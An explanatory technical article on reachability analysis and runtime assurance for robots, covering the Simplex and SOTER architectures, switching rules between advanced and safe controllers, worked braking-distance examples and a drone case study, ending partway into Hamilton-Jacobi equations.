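# Reachability analysis and runtime monitoring for robot safety without an exact environment model

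## Robots, models and two ways of checking safety

Reachability analysis uses mathematical methods to compute every state a machine could enter, so that engineers can check whether any of them is unsafe. Runtime monitoring means watching a machine while it works and raising an alarm when it breaks a safety rule or is about to. Robot builders use both, and they usually do the reachability analysis before the robot starts work. This analysis requires a model, which is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. Critics therefore object that the analysis needs an exact model, which nobody has outside a laboratory.

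This has become urgent because neural networks now control many robots. These networks often perform very well, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* as hard to interpret and unreliable in situations unlike their training data. When large language models command robots, their outputs also vary from run to run. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for such a model does not establish that the whole robot stays within its limits.

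### A robot, a shelf and a walking person

A warehouse robot is driving straight towards a shelf. Two numbers describe its *state* well enough: the gap g between bumper and shelf, in metres, and the speed v towards the shelf, in metres per second. The *control* u is whatever the robot's software chooses, here an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle) metres per second squared. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes over time. Here, the gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u.

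If the obstacle is a person walking down the aisle instead of a shelf, the gap shrinks at rate v + w, where w is the person's speed towards the robot. Control engineers call w a *disturbance* because the robot does not choose it. The term also covers things like a gust of wind or a slippery floor. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two planes that must stay five miles apart, in which one plane's steering is the control and the other's is the disturbance.

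A robot that isn't touching anything now may still be unable to avoid a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which will hit the wall whatever the driver does. For dynamics like the warehouse robot's, the paper derives the boundary between states where a collision can still be avoided and states where it can't. Braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so the robot can avoid a collision only if g is at least v²/2, which means 2 metres at a speed of 2 and half a metre at a speed of 1.

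The robot needs a larger gap when the obstacle is a person, who may walk towards it while it brakes. Suppose people in this warehouse walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. Braking takes v seconds, in which the person may cover 1.5v metres, so the robot must begin braking with a gap of at least v²/2 + 1.5v metres to stop before contact. At 2 metres per second, the gap is 5 metres instead of 2. The calculation uses only the person's top speed, so it doesn't require predicting what they will do. It doesn't rule out all contact, since a person can still walk into a parked robot.

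### Reachable sets

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) defines the *forward reachable set* at a given time as all states the system can occupy at that time if it starts from any allowed initial state and receives any allowed inputs. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the shelf and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. One second later, the gap is 1.5 metres if the robot braked throughout and 0.5 metres if it used full throttle. The gap can also be anything in between, so the robot isn't touching the shelf in any state in the set.

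Engineers can rarely compute the set exactly for a real robot, so they compute a larger one that is certain to contain it, called an *outer approximation*. If the larger set misses the shelf, so does the true one. The drawback is *conservatism*, or more caution than the real danger requires, which slows the robot or leaves tasks unfinished.

The check above covers only one second. At the end of that second, the full-throttle robot is half a metre from the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second, but it needs 2 metres to stop. To catch such cases, the analysis can start from the collision and work backwards. The *backward reachable set* of a collision holds all states from which the system can enter the collision within a given time. What "can" means here depends on whether the robot is trying to reach the target or avoid it. For a goal, such as a charging dock, Wetzlinger and Althoff collect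 the states from which the robot can steer into it despite the worst disturbance. For a collision, they collect the states from which the robot cannot avoid it, whichever control it applies.

Bansal and colleagues set up the collision case as a game. The control tries to keep the state away from the collision and the disturbance tries to bring it there. A state belongs to the backward reachable set if the disturbance has a strategy that, against every possible control, produces a collision at some moment before time runs out. The disturbance may respond to the control of the present instant but not to future ones. Nobody supposes that the wind is plotting against the robot. The point of the assumption is that, of all the disturbances that might occur, one will happen to be the worst. (Bansal and colleagues use *set* for arrival at exactly the end of the period and *tube* for arrival at any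 time during it. Safety work nearly always wants the latter, and often calls it a set anyway.)

The classical method solves this game on a grid of possible states. Each grid point starts with a value equal to its distance from the set of collision states, negative for points inside the set. The software then steps backwards in time and updates every point, assuming that the control maximizes the value and the disturbance minimizes it. Points that end up below zero belong to the backward reachable set. For states outside it, the same calculation yields a control that keeps the robot out.

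The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the warehouse robot's two variables need 10,000 points, and a machine with six needs a trillion. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites this growth as the reason the classical method is limited to systems with few variables. Wetzlinger and Althoff avoid the grid by computing how whole geometric shapes evolve under the dynamics. Their method handles well over a hundred variables, but only for linear systems, in which effects simply add up.

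The backward reachable set also depends on the length of the period. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second with 1.8 metres to go. Full braking for one second covers 1.5 metres, so the one-second set does not include this robot, but it still crashes about 0.4 seconds later. Lengthening the period enlarges the set until it includes every state with g below v²/2. The remaining states form an *invariant set*, meaning that some controller, in this case one that simply brakes, can always keep the robot within them. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel.

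Invariance extends a guarantee about the next second to all later time, so an invariant set is the natural choice for a *safe region*, the set of states the robot must never leave. The size of the safe region depends on the robot's controller. A controller that brakes at half strength needs v² metres to stop from speed v, or 4 metres at a speed of 2. Half of that distance is conservatism, because braking at full strength would stop the robot in 2 metres.

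### Watching a running robot

A proof made at design time covers every run that the model allows. Model checking, one of the techniques that Manganaris and colleagues survey, explores all possible executions of a simplified model and either confirms the rule or produces a run that breaks it. Falsification is weaker because it only searches for a run that breaks the rule, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the rule always holds. These methods all check a model of the robot, so if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the robot can still hit the shelf even though the proof is valid for the model.

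A *runtime monitor* checks only the run now under way. If the rule is that the gap must stay above half a metre, the monitor reads the distance sensor many times a second and compares each reading with that limit. It can also report a margin. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about changing quantities, which comes with a score for how strongly a signal satisfies or violates a rule. Here the score would be the smallest gap so far, in metres, minus 0.5. The monitor can do this without any description of the motors, the floor or the neural network controlling the robot.

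But an alarm at half a metre comes too late for a robot that needs 2 metres to stop. To warn in time, a monitor must account for stopping distance, which requires at least a rough model of the brakes. If the obstacle is a walking person, the monitor must also assume some limit on walking speed. Monitoring therefore involves some modelling too, and differs from a design-time proof mainly in that it starts from the measured current state instead of covering every state the robot might be in.

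*Runtime assurance* combines a monitor with the power to change or replace the robot's commands. Hobbs and colleagues open with a case that shows why that power matters. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called out "altitude", then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

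People resent needless interventions. The developers of that system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot told them that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, they had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided to count a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

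### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance was developed for factory software rather than robots. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) were concerned that manufacturers were afraid to update their software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department had improved a production process, but the line manager refused to change the control code because the last attempt had stopped the line.

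The standard protection against failure, having several identical computers vote, made upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the upgraded ones, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new code makes the system fail. The Simplex architecture instead lets controllers disagree and checks whether the physical system they control stays within its limits. In a demonstration, the team controlled an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and the bugs could not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a chip-manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

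Lui Sha, the computer scientist behind the design, named the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with an example in which a system has two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from adding or altering items, and checks that its output is in order, which is quick. If the check fails or time runs out, the system uses the slow program instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

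A command to a robot is harder to check than a sorted list, since there may be no way to tell whether a given burst of throttle is "correct". Sha requires only that the simple controller can still keep the system stable from the state after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747, in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should always fly within the limits the backup can handle.

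A Simplex system has three parts. The *advanced controller* is the high-performance one that nobody has proved safe. The *safe controller* is slower and verified. The *decision module* checks at regular intervals which of them should be in charge. (The names vary a great deal. Hobbs and colleagues list about ten for the safe controller alone.)

In the warehouse, the advanced controller might be a neural network that picks efficient routes, and the safe controller might only brake. Suppose the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds and the robot approaches the shelf at 2 metres per second. Stopping takes 2 metres, but the module must switch earlier because the network may apply full throttle until the next check. In those 0.1 seconds the robot would cover about 0.2 metres and speed up to 2.1 metres per second, from which it needs another 2.2 metres to stop. So the module must hand control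 to the safe controller at a gap of about 2.4 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general method, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts. To decide when to hand control back, the SOTER programming framework uses a smaller, *safer region* inside the safe one.

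Engineers must verify the safe controller and the decision module, but not the advanced controller. They can therefore retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating the verification, which makes the design attractive for robots that learn. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and run them on a separate part of the computer, isolated from the safety functions. Their two test machines show that the switching rule depends on what engineers can model. For a pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the safe controller recovers. For a wheeled rover, they chose an envelope of limits on speed and distance to obstacles, which they recommend when equations covering the unsafe situations are hard to write.

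### What a model of the environment covers

"The model" may refer to any of four things, and a robot's designers may know some of them far better than others. Each can also be exact or bounded. An *exact model* predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings without error. A *bounded model* gives only limits within which the truth is assumed to lie. The warehouse figures below are illustrative.

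| What the model describes | Exact version | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own motion | Full braking is exactly 1 m/s² | Full braking is at least 0.8 m/s², whatever the load |
| Where obstacles are | A floor plan without error | Every shelf stands within 5 cm of its place on the plan |
| How other agents move | The path the person will take | The person walks at no more than 1.5 m/s, in any direction |
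| What the sensors miss | A complete list of what is hidden | The scanner finds every person in open view within 8 m; anyone may be behind a shelf |

Hobbs and colleagues write a bounded model as ordinary dynamics plus a disturbance that may take any value in a fixed set. A guarantee has to hold for every value in the set, and it no longer applies if the actual disturbance falls outside. For example, stopping from 2 metres per second takes up to 2.5 metres with the weaker brakes in the table, so a robot that keeps that distance from the shelf will not hit it, whether its brakes are good or bad. Hobbs and colleagues also note that a new and more complex model sometimes predicts worse than the simple one it replaced.

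The last row of the table is the easiest to forget. A robot may have good brakes, a correct floor plan and a valid upper limit on how fast people walk, and still hit someone who steps out from behind a shelf. Zheng and colleagues stress that sensor noise and blocked views affect the software's list of objects. They want the perception software to pass on its uncertainty and to report "unknown" instead of guessing.

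Unknown surroundings are also different from *dynamic* ones, in which obstacles move. An unlit storeroom for which the robot has no map is unknown but *static*, so a shelf stays where the robot first located it. A fully mapped warehouse with people in it is known but dynamic, and the robot's information about where the people are goes out of date. Half a second after the scanner stops detecting a person, that person may be anywhere within 0.75 metres of their last detected position, and after four seconds anywhere within 6 metres.

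## Safe and safer regions among fixed obstacles

A Simplex system has to decide when to take control away from the advanced controller and when to give it back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), an advanced controller that issued a dangerous command in the original design stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. Operators can do this in a factory, but a drone on patrol would have to finish its flight under the slow controller.

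Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, worked out conditions under which a robot can return control automatically without ever leaving its safe region. SOTER is a programming framework in which engineers write the controllers and describe two regions, and a compiler turns these into code that runs on common robot platforms. In the main study, a drone patrols a simulated city and has a map of the houses and cars, which don't move. This is the easiest case, because the safe region doesn't change while the robot moves.

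### The module and its switching rule

A SOTER program consists of small programs called nodes, which run at fixed times. On each run, a node reads the latest messages on certain channels, computes a result and publishes it on other channels. For example, the node that steers the drone runs every 10 milliseconds. It reads the drone's position and next waypoint (the next point it should fly to) and publishes a control command.

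A runtime assurance module is a tuple (N_ac, N_sc, N_dm, Δ, φ_safe, φ_safer). Its elements are the advanced controller, the safe controller, the decision module, the period Δ at which the decision module runs, the safe region and the safer region. The compiler generates the decision module, so engineers don't write it themselves.

The switching rule uses reachable sets. Reach(s, SC, t) stands for all states the system can enter within t seconds of state s while the safe controller is in charge. Reach(s, any, t) stands for all states it can enter under any commands whatsoever. This second set covers everything the advanced controller might do, however badly someone trained it, so nobody has to analyse that controller. Once every Δ seconds, the decision module applies the following rule:

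- If the safe controller is in charge and the current state lies in φ_safer, the advanced controller takes over.
- If the advanced controller is in charge and some state in Reach(s, any, 2Δ) lies outside φ_safe, the safe controller takes over.
- Otherwise, the same controller stays in charge.

The module looks two periods ahead so that the second period covers any wait for the safe controller to act. If the module looked ahead by only Δ and found no danger, the robot could be at the very edge of the safe region by the module's next run. The module would then switch, but the safe controller runs on its own schedule and might not issue a command for up to another Δ.

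### Conditions P1 to P3

The rule works only with a good safe controller and compatible regions, so Desai and colleagues call a module *well-formed* only if it meets several conditions.

P1 requires both controllers to run at least once every Δ and to publish on the same channels, so that one can replace the other.

P2a requires that Reach(φ_safe, SC, ∞) lie inside φ_safe. If the safe controller takes over anywhere in the safe region, it must keep the robot in that region forever, which makes the region an invariant set under that controller.

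P2b requires that, from every state in φ_safe, the safe controller bring the robot into φ_safer within some finite time and hold it there for at least Δ. The holding time matters because the decision module looks only once per period and could miss a robot that passed through quickly. (The formula in the paper is stricter, apparently by accident. It covers every state along the way, including the first, so the robot would have to be in φ_safer from the start. The sentence that explains the formula has the sensible meaning.)

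P3 requires that Reach(φ_safer, any, 2Δ) lie inside φ_safe. This means that a robot starting in the safer region cannot leave the safe region within 2Δ, whatever commands it receives.

It is easy to violate P2a by choosing the obvious safe region. Suppose a warehouse robot with better brakes than the earlier one is driving straight at a wall at v = 1 m/s. It can accelerate at up to a = 1 m/s² and brake at b = 2 m/s², and its decision module runs every Δ = 0.1 seconds. An engineer might define the safe region as every state in which the gap d to the wall is above zero. If the gap is 0.23 metres, this rule leaves the advanced controller in charge, because the robot can cover at most 0.22 metres in the next 0.2 seconds. But braking from 1 m/s takes 0.25 metres, so the robot can no longer avoid the wall. P2a excludes this definition because no controller can keep the gap above zero from every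 state in the region. The definition d ≥ v²/(2b) works, and requires a gap of at least 0.25 metres at this speed.

### Why a well-formed module is safe

The main theorem in *SOTER* concerns a statement that stays true at every moment if it is true at the start. The statement is that one of two things holds:

- the safe controller is in charge and the robot is in φ_safe, or
- the advanced controller is in charge and no commands could take the robot out of φ_safe within the next Δ.

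Either way, the robot is in the safe region. The active controller can change only when the decision module runs, so the proof covers the four possible outcomes of one such run, at time T.

*The safe controller stays in charge.* The robot is in φ_safe, and P2a keeps it there.

*The safe controller hands over to the advanced controller.* The decision module makes this switch only in φ_safer, where P3 guarantees that no commands can take the robot out of φ_safe before T + 2Δ. At any moment up to T + Δ, at least Δ of that guarantee is left, as the statement requires. The module runs again by T + Δ, before the guarantee expires.

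*The advanced controller stays in charge.* The module has just checked that no commands can take the robot out of φ_safe before T + 2Δ. The rest of the argument is the same as for a handover from φ_safer.

*The advanced controller loses control.* The check has failed, so some commands could take the robot out of φ_safe in less than 2Δ. But the statement was true just before T, so the robot cannot leave φ_safe within the next Δ. P1 ensures that the safe controller runs at least once in that time, and P2a applies from then on.

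This argument does not use P2b, so a robot that violated P2b would still be safe, but it might never return to its advanced controller. The only facts the argument uses about the advanced controller are how often it runs and where it publishes. This makes the module conservative, because it must allow for commands that a sensible controller would never issue, such as full throttle towards a wall. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that analysing the actual controller would be more precise, but it could then no longer be treated as a black box.

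A robot usually has more than one safety rule, so the paper also has a theorem about combining modules. If several well-formed modules share no nodes and never publish on the same channel, each keeps its guarantee when they run together. This lets engineers verify a planner, a flight controller and a battery manager separately.

### The largest safer region

A larger safer region lets the advanced controller return sooner. To find how large it can be, Desai and colleagues define R(φ, t) as the set of states in φ from which no commands can take the system out of φ within t seconds. The reachable set of a region is the union of the reachable sets of its states, so P3 holds exactly when the system cannot leave φ_safe within 2Δ from any state in φ_safer. This means that P3 holds exactly when φ_safer lies within R(φ_safe, 2Δ). An engineer can choose any part of this set as the safer region, provided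 the safe controller can reach it.

For the robot and the wall, the set has a simple formula. The worst the advanced controller can do for 0.2 seconds is apply full throttle. The robot then covers 2vΔ + 2aΔ² = 0.22 metres and reaches a speed of v + 2aΔ = 1.2 m/s. It must still be in the safe region at that point, so it needs enough room to brake from the higher speed, which is another 0.36 metres. Altogether:

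d ≥ 2vΔ + 2aΔ² + (v + 2aΔ)²/2b = 0.58 metres

The table gives the required gaps, rounded to the nearest centimetre, at four speeds. The middle column shows R(φ_safe, Δ), the states from which the robot cannot leave the safe region within one period.

| Speed towards the wall | Safe region, φ_safe | Cannot leave it within Δ | Largest safer region, R(φ_safe, 2Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm |
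| 0.5 m/s | 6 cm | 15 cm | 24 cm |
| 1 m/s | 25 cm | 41 cm | 58 cm |
| 2 m/s | 100 cm | 131 cm | 163 cm |

In the worst case the rule allows from a gap of 60 centimetres at 1 m/s, the robot still stops before the wall. The gap exceeds the required 58 centimetres, so the decision module leaves the neural network in charge, and the network applies full throttle. When the module next runs, 0.1 seconds later, the gap is 49.5 centimetres and the speed is 1.1 m/s, which requires a gap of about 66 centimetres, so the module switches to the safe controller. That controller's scheduled turn has just passed, so the network's last command stays in force for another 0.1 seconds. The gap is then 38 centimetres and the speed 1.2 m/s. Braking takes 36 centimetres, which leaves the robot 2 centimetres from the wall.

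Where the safer region begins depends strongly on Δ. At 1 m/s, it begins at 28 centimetres, barely beyond the braking distance, if the decision module runs every 0.01 seconds, and at 2.5 metres if the module runs every half second. SOTER leaves the choice of Δ to the programmer. A shorter period gives the advanced controller more room, but it also brings the boundaries of the regions closer together, which can make control switch back and forth more often.

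The same distance appears in an earlier proof that a computer has checked. *SOTER* leaves it to other tools to verify P2 and P3 for a particular robot, and *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) is an example of what such a verification involves. Its robot may always brake, but it may accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv)

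where ε is the longest time that can pass between two control decisions. With ε = 2Δ = 0.2 seconds, this is again 0.58 metres at 1 m/s and 0.03 metres at rest. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof with symbols in place of numbers, so the result holds for any brakes, any engine and any delay, and for circular paths as well as straight ones. Part of the price is some extra conservatism. To simplify the arithmetic, the proof compares positions along the two coordinate axes separately, so a robot that approaches an obstacle diagonally may have to keep up to 1.4 times the necessary distance.

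Nesti and colleagues set the safer region for their pendulum by experiment instead of deriving it from a condition like P3. They use an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which they calculate that the safe controller recovers. Control returns to the neural network when the index falls below 0.1. They note that the monitor should predict the state one step ahead, since a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that P3 does.

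### Why braking is not enough

In the run above, the robot stopped 2 centimetres from the wall. It will remain safe there as long as the safe controller holds the brakes. But a robot at rest needs a gap of 3 centimetres to be in the safer region, because full throttle for 0.2 seconds would take it 2 centimetres forward and it would need 1 more to stop. If the safe controller can only brake, the gap will never grow, so the decision module will never return control and the robot will stay where it is until someone moves it.

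P2b rules this out. It applies to every state in the safe region, including those within 3 centimetres of the wall, so the safe controller must be able to reverse as well as brake. In this example, it would stop the robot, back it up to a gap of, say, 5 centimetres, and hold it there for at least 0.1 seconds so that the decision module detects it there. Most interventions won't require reversing. If the safe controller takes over when the robot is 50 centimetres from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the robot stops 25 centimetres from the wall, well inside the safer region.

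Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a safe controller of this more active kind. The controller brakes the rover to a stop, picks a random heading that the distance sensors show to be safe, turns the rover, and drives off. The neural network gets control back when every sensor reads at least 0.81 metres. This threshold is the sum of a fixed 0.2-metre safety distance, the braking distance from top speed, the distance covered in five time steps, and a centimetre for blind spots between sensors.

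Whether such a manoeuvre succeeds depends on the surroundings. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the rover could never have 0.81 metres clear on both sides, so the network would not get control back until the rover had left. P2b therefore depends partly on the building, and an engineer who has verified it in one warehouse must verify it again in another with narrower aisles.

### The drone study

Desai and colleagues applied this approach to a quadcopter running the open-source PX4 autopilot. They used PX4's routines for flying between waypoints as the advanced controller. These routines are built for speed, and when the drone had to visit four points repeatedly, it overshot at high speed and flew through places occupied by obstacles.

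For the safe controller, the team used *FaSTrack* (2017), which pairs a simple planner with a controller that follows the plan. Before the flight, a Hamilton-Jacobi computation (the game between control and disturbance described earlier) finds the greatest distance the drone can stray from the plan under the worst disturbance. It also produces a look-up table of commands that keep the drone within this distance. During the flight, the software enlarges every obstacle by the same distance and plans around the enlarged obstacles. For the quadcopter, the distance was 0.313 metres. The team assumed that the drone doesn't turn about its vertical axis, which reduced the model from twelve variables to ten. A single grid over all ten would still be far too large, so the team split the computation into smaller ones.

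The decision module also relies on a computation done in advance. A level-set program, which steps a function backwards in time in the same way, assigns each state a number that is positive inside R(φ_safe, 2Δ), zero on its boundary and negative outside. In flight, the decision module only looks up the number for the current state. The team chose the largest safer region that P3 permits, so the module uses the same number to decide when the safe controller takes over and when it hands back control.

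One step of the construction is less strict than the theory. The paper defines φ_safe for the drone as all space that no obstacle occupies, which is the same "gap above zero" definition that failed for the robot and the wall. A drone flying fast towards a house is in that region until it hits the house. Whether the safe controller satisfies P2a therefore depends on the speeds the drone can actually reach near obstacles, and the paper relies on FaSTrack for this without a separate proof. The paper avoids this problem in a smaller example, where a car must climb a hill without falling off a cliff, by computing the safe region from position and speed together.

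The drone took about 10 seconds to fly from the first point to the last under the autopilot alone, with a risk of collision. It took about 14 seconds with the SOTER module and about 24 under the safe controller alone. These times come from one short course, but they show the benefit of switching back to the autopilot automatically. Without that switch, the drone would fly the rest of its patrol under the slower safe controller after its first intervention.

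A separate module protects the drone from running out of power. Its advanced controller passes on the current flight plan, and its safe controller lands the drone. The module must switch to the safe controller while the drone still has enough charge to land. The decision module therefore subtracts the most charge that any commands could use in 2Δ from the current charge, and compares the result with the charge needed to descend from the greatest height the drone reaches. This overestimates the charge needed when the drone is flying low, but the team could calculate it in advance. The advanced controller regains control when the battery is above 85%. Because landing doesn't charge the battery, P2b holds here only if something recharges the drone on the ground.

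The team also planted bugs in the route planner, so that some of its plans led through obstacles. SOTER lets programmers attach a requirement to a channel. Here the requirement was that plans avoid obstacles, and SOTER blocked every plan that violated it.

### 34 crashes

In a longer test, the protected drone flew for 104 simulated hours. Safe controllers intervened 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. That is about one crash every three hours, a high rate for a system with a safety proof.

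These crashes happened because the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough for the drone to recover after the decision module switched to it. The theorem assumes that every node runs exactly on schedule and that its computation takes no time. The team's code relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which may delay a program while it runs others. So the crashes don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its guarantee leaves little room for delay. Suppose the robot facing the wall is exactly at the edge of its safer region, at 58 centimetres and 1 m/s, and the safe controller acts 0.05 seconds later than the theorem allows. With the network at full throttle throughout, the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

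These crashes came from gaps in the designers' knowledge of their own computer, not from errors in the map's obstacle positions. Such gaps are easier to fix than gaps in their knowledge of a city.

Nesti and colleagues designed their system around this problem. In the pendulum version, the monitor and the safe controller run on a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, while the isolated neural network runs on Linux. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the pendulum's state and whether the network has delivered a fresh command, so a late command also triggers a switch to the safe controller. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle, including the network's computation, took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A late command from the network is harmless in this design as long as the safe controller runs on time. The rover was less protected because its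 safety functions ran on a stripped-down version of Linux.

### Checking waypoints instead of reachable sets

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) moved the framework to the Robot Operating System, the software on which many research robots run. It keeps the three-part structure, but the monitors in its case studies are much simpler. They check whether any of the next few waypoints in the robot's current plan is in a dangerous place. Δ now stands for a number of waypoints instead of a length of time.

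In one study, a drone explores a square area with four walls. The planner has no information about the walls, so it sometimes sends the drone very close to them. When the monitor finds a waypoint too near a wall, the safe controller brings the drone back to the middle. Looking two waypoints ahead instead of one keeps the drone farther from the walls.

In the other study, two wheeled robots make deliveries, with separate monitors for low battery, for leaving the permitted area and for collisions between the robots. If both robots are heading for the same place, one waits. Several monitors may raise an alarm at once, so the programmers ranked the alarms by hand, with collisions first and low battery last.

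Waypoint checks are fast and require no model of the motors. But they test the planned path, not the robot's actual motion, so they work only if the robot follows its plan closely. The drone that overshot in the original study did not. A waypoint half a metre from a wall may pass the check, but the robot with the good brakes needs a metre to stop if it arrives at 2 m/s. The proof for the original rule doesn't apply to waypoint checks either, because it requires the decision module to check everything the robot could do in the next 2Δ seconds. A programmer could restore the guarantee by adding a tested limit on how far the robot strays from its plan, and FaSTrack computes such a limit.

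Later frameworks kept the formal conditions and made the modules more flexible. In *ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023), which shares two developers with the original SOTER, a module may contain several safe controllers and several advanced ones, each for particular situations. A well-formed module still guarantees whatever its safe controllers guarantee. Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested the framework in five case studies, in simulation and on a real robot.

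Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, also use several safe controllers. A Simplex system can let the advanced controller act only within the safe controller's proven region. To ease this limit, they analyse the candidate controllers at design time and have the robot construct a safe region for its current situation as it drives. The designers therefore don't have to compute one fixed region for the worst situation the robot might meet. The decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

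### What SOTER takes for granted

The guarantee for the drone assumes that its computers run on schedule, the obstacles are fixed, the drone has a correct map of them, there is no wind, and the drone's estimates of its own position and speed are trustworthy. It also assumes that other tools can establish that P2 and P3 hold. Desai and colleagues explicitly leave this task to existing methods for designing controllers and computing reachable sets.

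Some of these assumptions are easier to give up than others. FaSTrack already allows for a worst-case disturbance, so wind of limited strength would increase the tracking error and widen the margins around the buildings. The margins can also cover error in the position estimate, if that error has a known limit. The proof still holds with either change, because it only requires that the reachable sets contain everything that can actually happen.

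Desai and colleagues also ran an experiment without a map, in which a drone explores a walled area. Because the positions of the walls aren't known in advance, the drone can't use a precomputed reachable set. Instead, the decision module switches to the safe controller if flying at top speed in any direction for 2Δ could take the drone past a wall it has just detected. For a drone with a top speed of 5 m/s and a Δ of 0.1 seconds, that is a margin of 1 metre. The safer region is a patch in the middle that is known to be free, and the safe controller flies the drone back there. This check is more cautious than the precomputed one, and fast enough to run in flight. It leaves out the stopping distance, so it is sufficient only for a drone that can stop almost at once, but an engineer could calculate that distance from the drone's top speed and braking power and add it to the margin.

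Moving obstacles are a bigger change, and the drone study had none. If the wall were a person walking towards the robot, the person's movement as well as the robot's would reduce the 58 centimetres.

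## Does reachability analysis need an exact model?

The SOTER drone had a correct map of a city in which nothing moved. Most robots have no such map, and the case against using reachability analysis for them usually runs as follows:

1. A reachable set is only as good as the model behind it.
2. Nobody has an exact model of a real street, forest or busy warehouse.
3. Reachability analysis is therefore infeasible in such places, and runtime monitoring must replace it.

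The two premises are true. But the conclusion follows only if a set computed from an inexact model is worthless, and it isn't.

Researchers who work on alternatives to reachability analysis tend to make weaker claims than that it needs an exact model. Desai and colleagues write that reachability methods "require an explicit representation of the robot dynamics" and often scale badly when a system has many discrete states. They add that the model engineers verify may differ from the software the robot runs. Mohammad, Higgins and Bezzo (2024) object in *A GP-based Robust Motion Planning Framework for Agile Autonomous Robot Navigation* that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability "requires an accurate model of the system", and that neural networks trained to imitate reachable sets have the same requirement. Their method learns from simulated runs to predict when a robot's route planner will fail.

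*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that shields, which are programs that block a learned controller's unsafe actions, "typically assume knowledge of system dynamics" and "a conservative environment model". It says much the same of barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system cannot leave a region, and of safety filters, which correct dangerous commands.

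A model can be explicit, accurate, or conservative without being exact. An explicit model is written down, an accurate model is close to the truth, and a conservative model overestimates danger rather than underestimating it.

### Where the disturbance enters the equation

A Hamilton-Jacobi computation needs a rule ẋ = f(x, u, d), which gives the rate of change of the state x under a control u from a set U and a disturbance d from a set D. It also needs a function ℓ(x) that is zero or negative in a collision and positive otherwise. For the warehouse robot, ℓ(x) can be the gap g to the obstacle.

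Bajcsy, in *Updating Safety Online*, a lecture on robot safety, defines the value V(T, x) of a state as the smallest ℓ that occurs within T seconds, if the control tries to keep ℓ large and the disturbance tries to make it small. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable set. The value function solves the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

min{ H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂T, ℓ(x) − V(T, x) } = 0, starting from V(0, x) = ℓ(x)

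H(x, ∇V) = max over u in U, min over d in D, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

(Authors who count time upwards to zero write the time derivative with a plus sign.) The gradient ∇V measures how strongly the value depends on each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes as the robot moves. H is this rate under the best control and the worst disturbance. At every state, the smaller of the two terms in braces is zero. If the right-hand term is zero, V equals ℓ, so the robot can avoid ever being closer to a collision than it is now. If V is smaller than ℓ, the robot may get closer to a collision, and V changes at rate H as the period grows longer.

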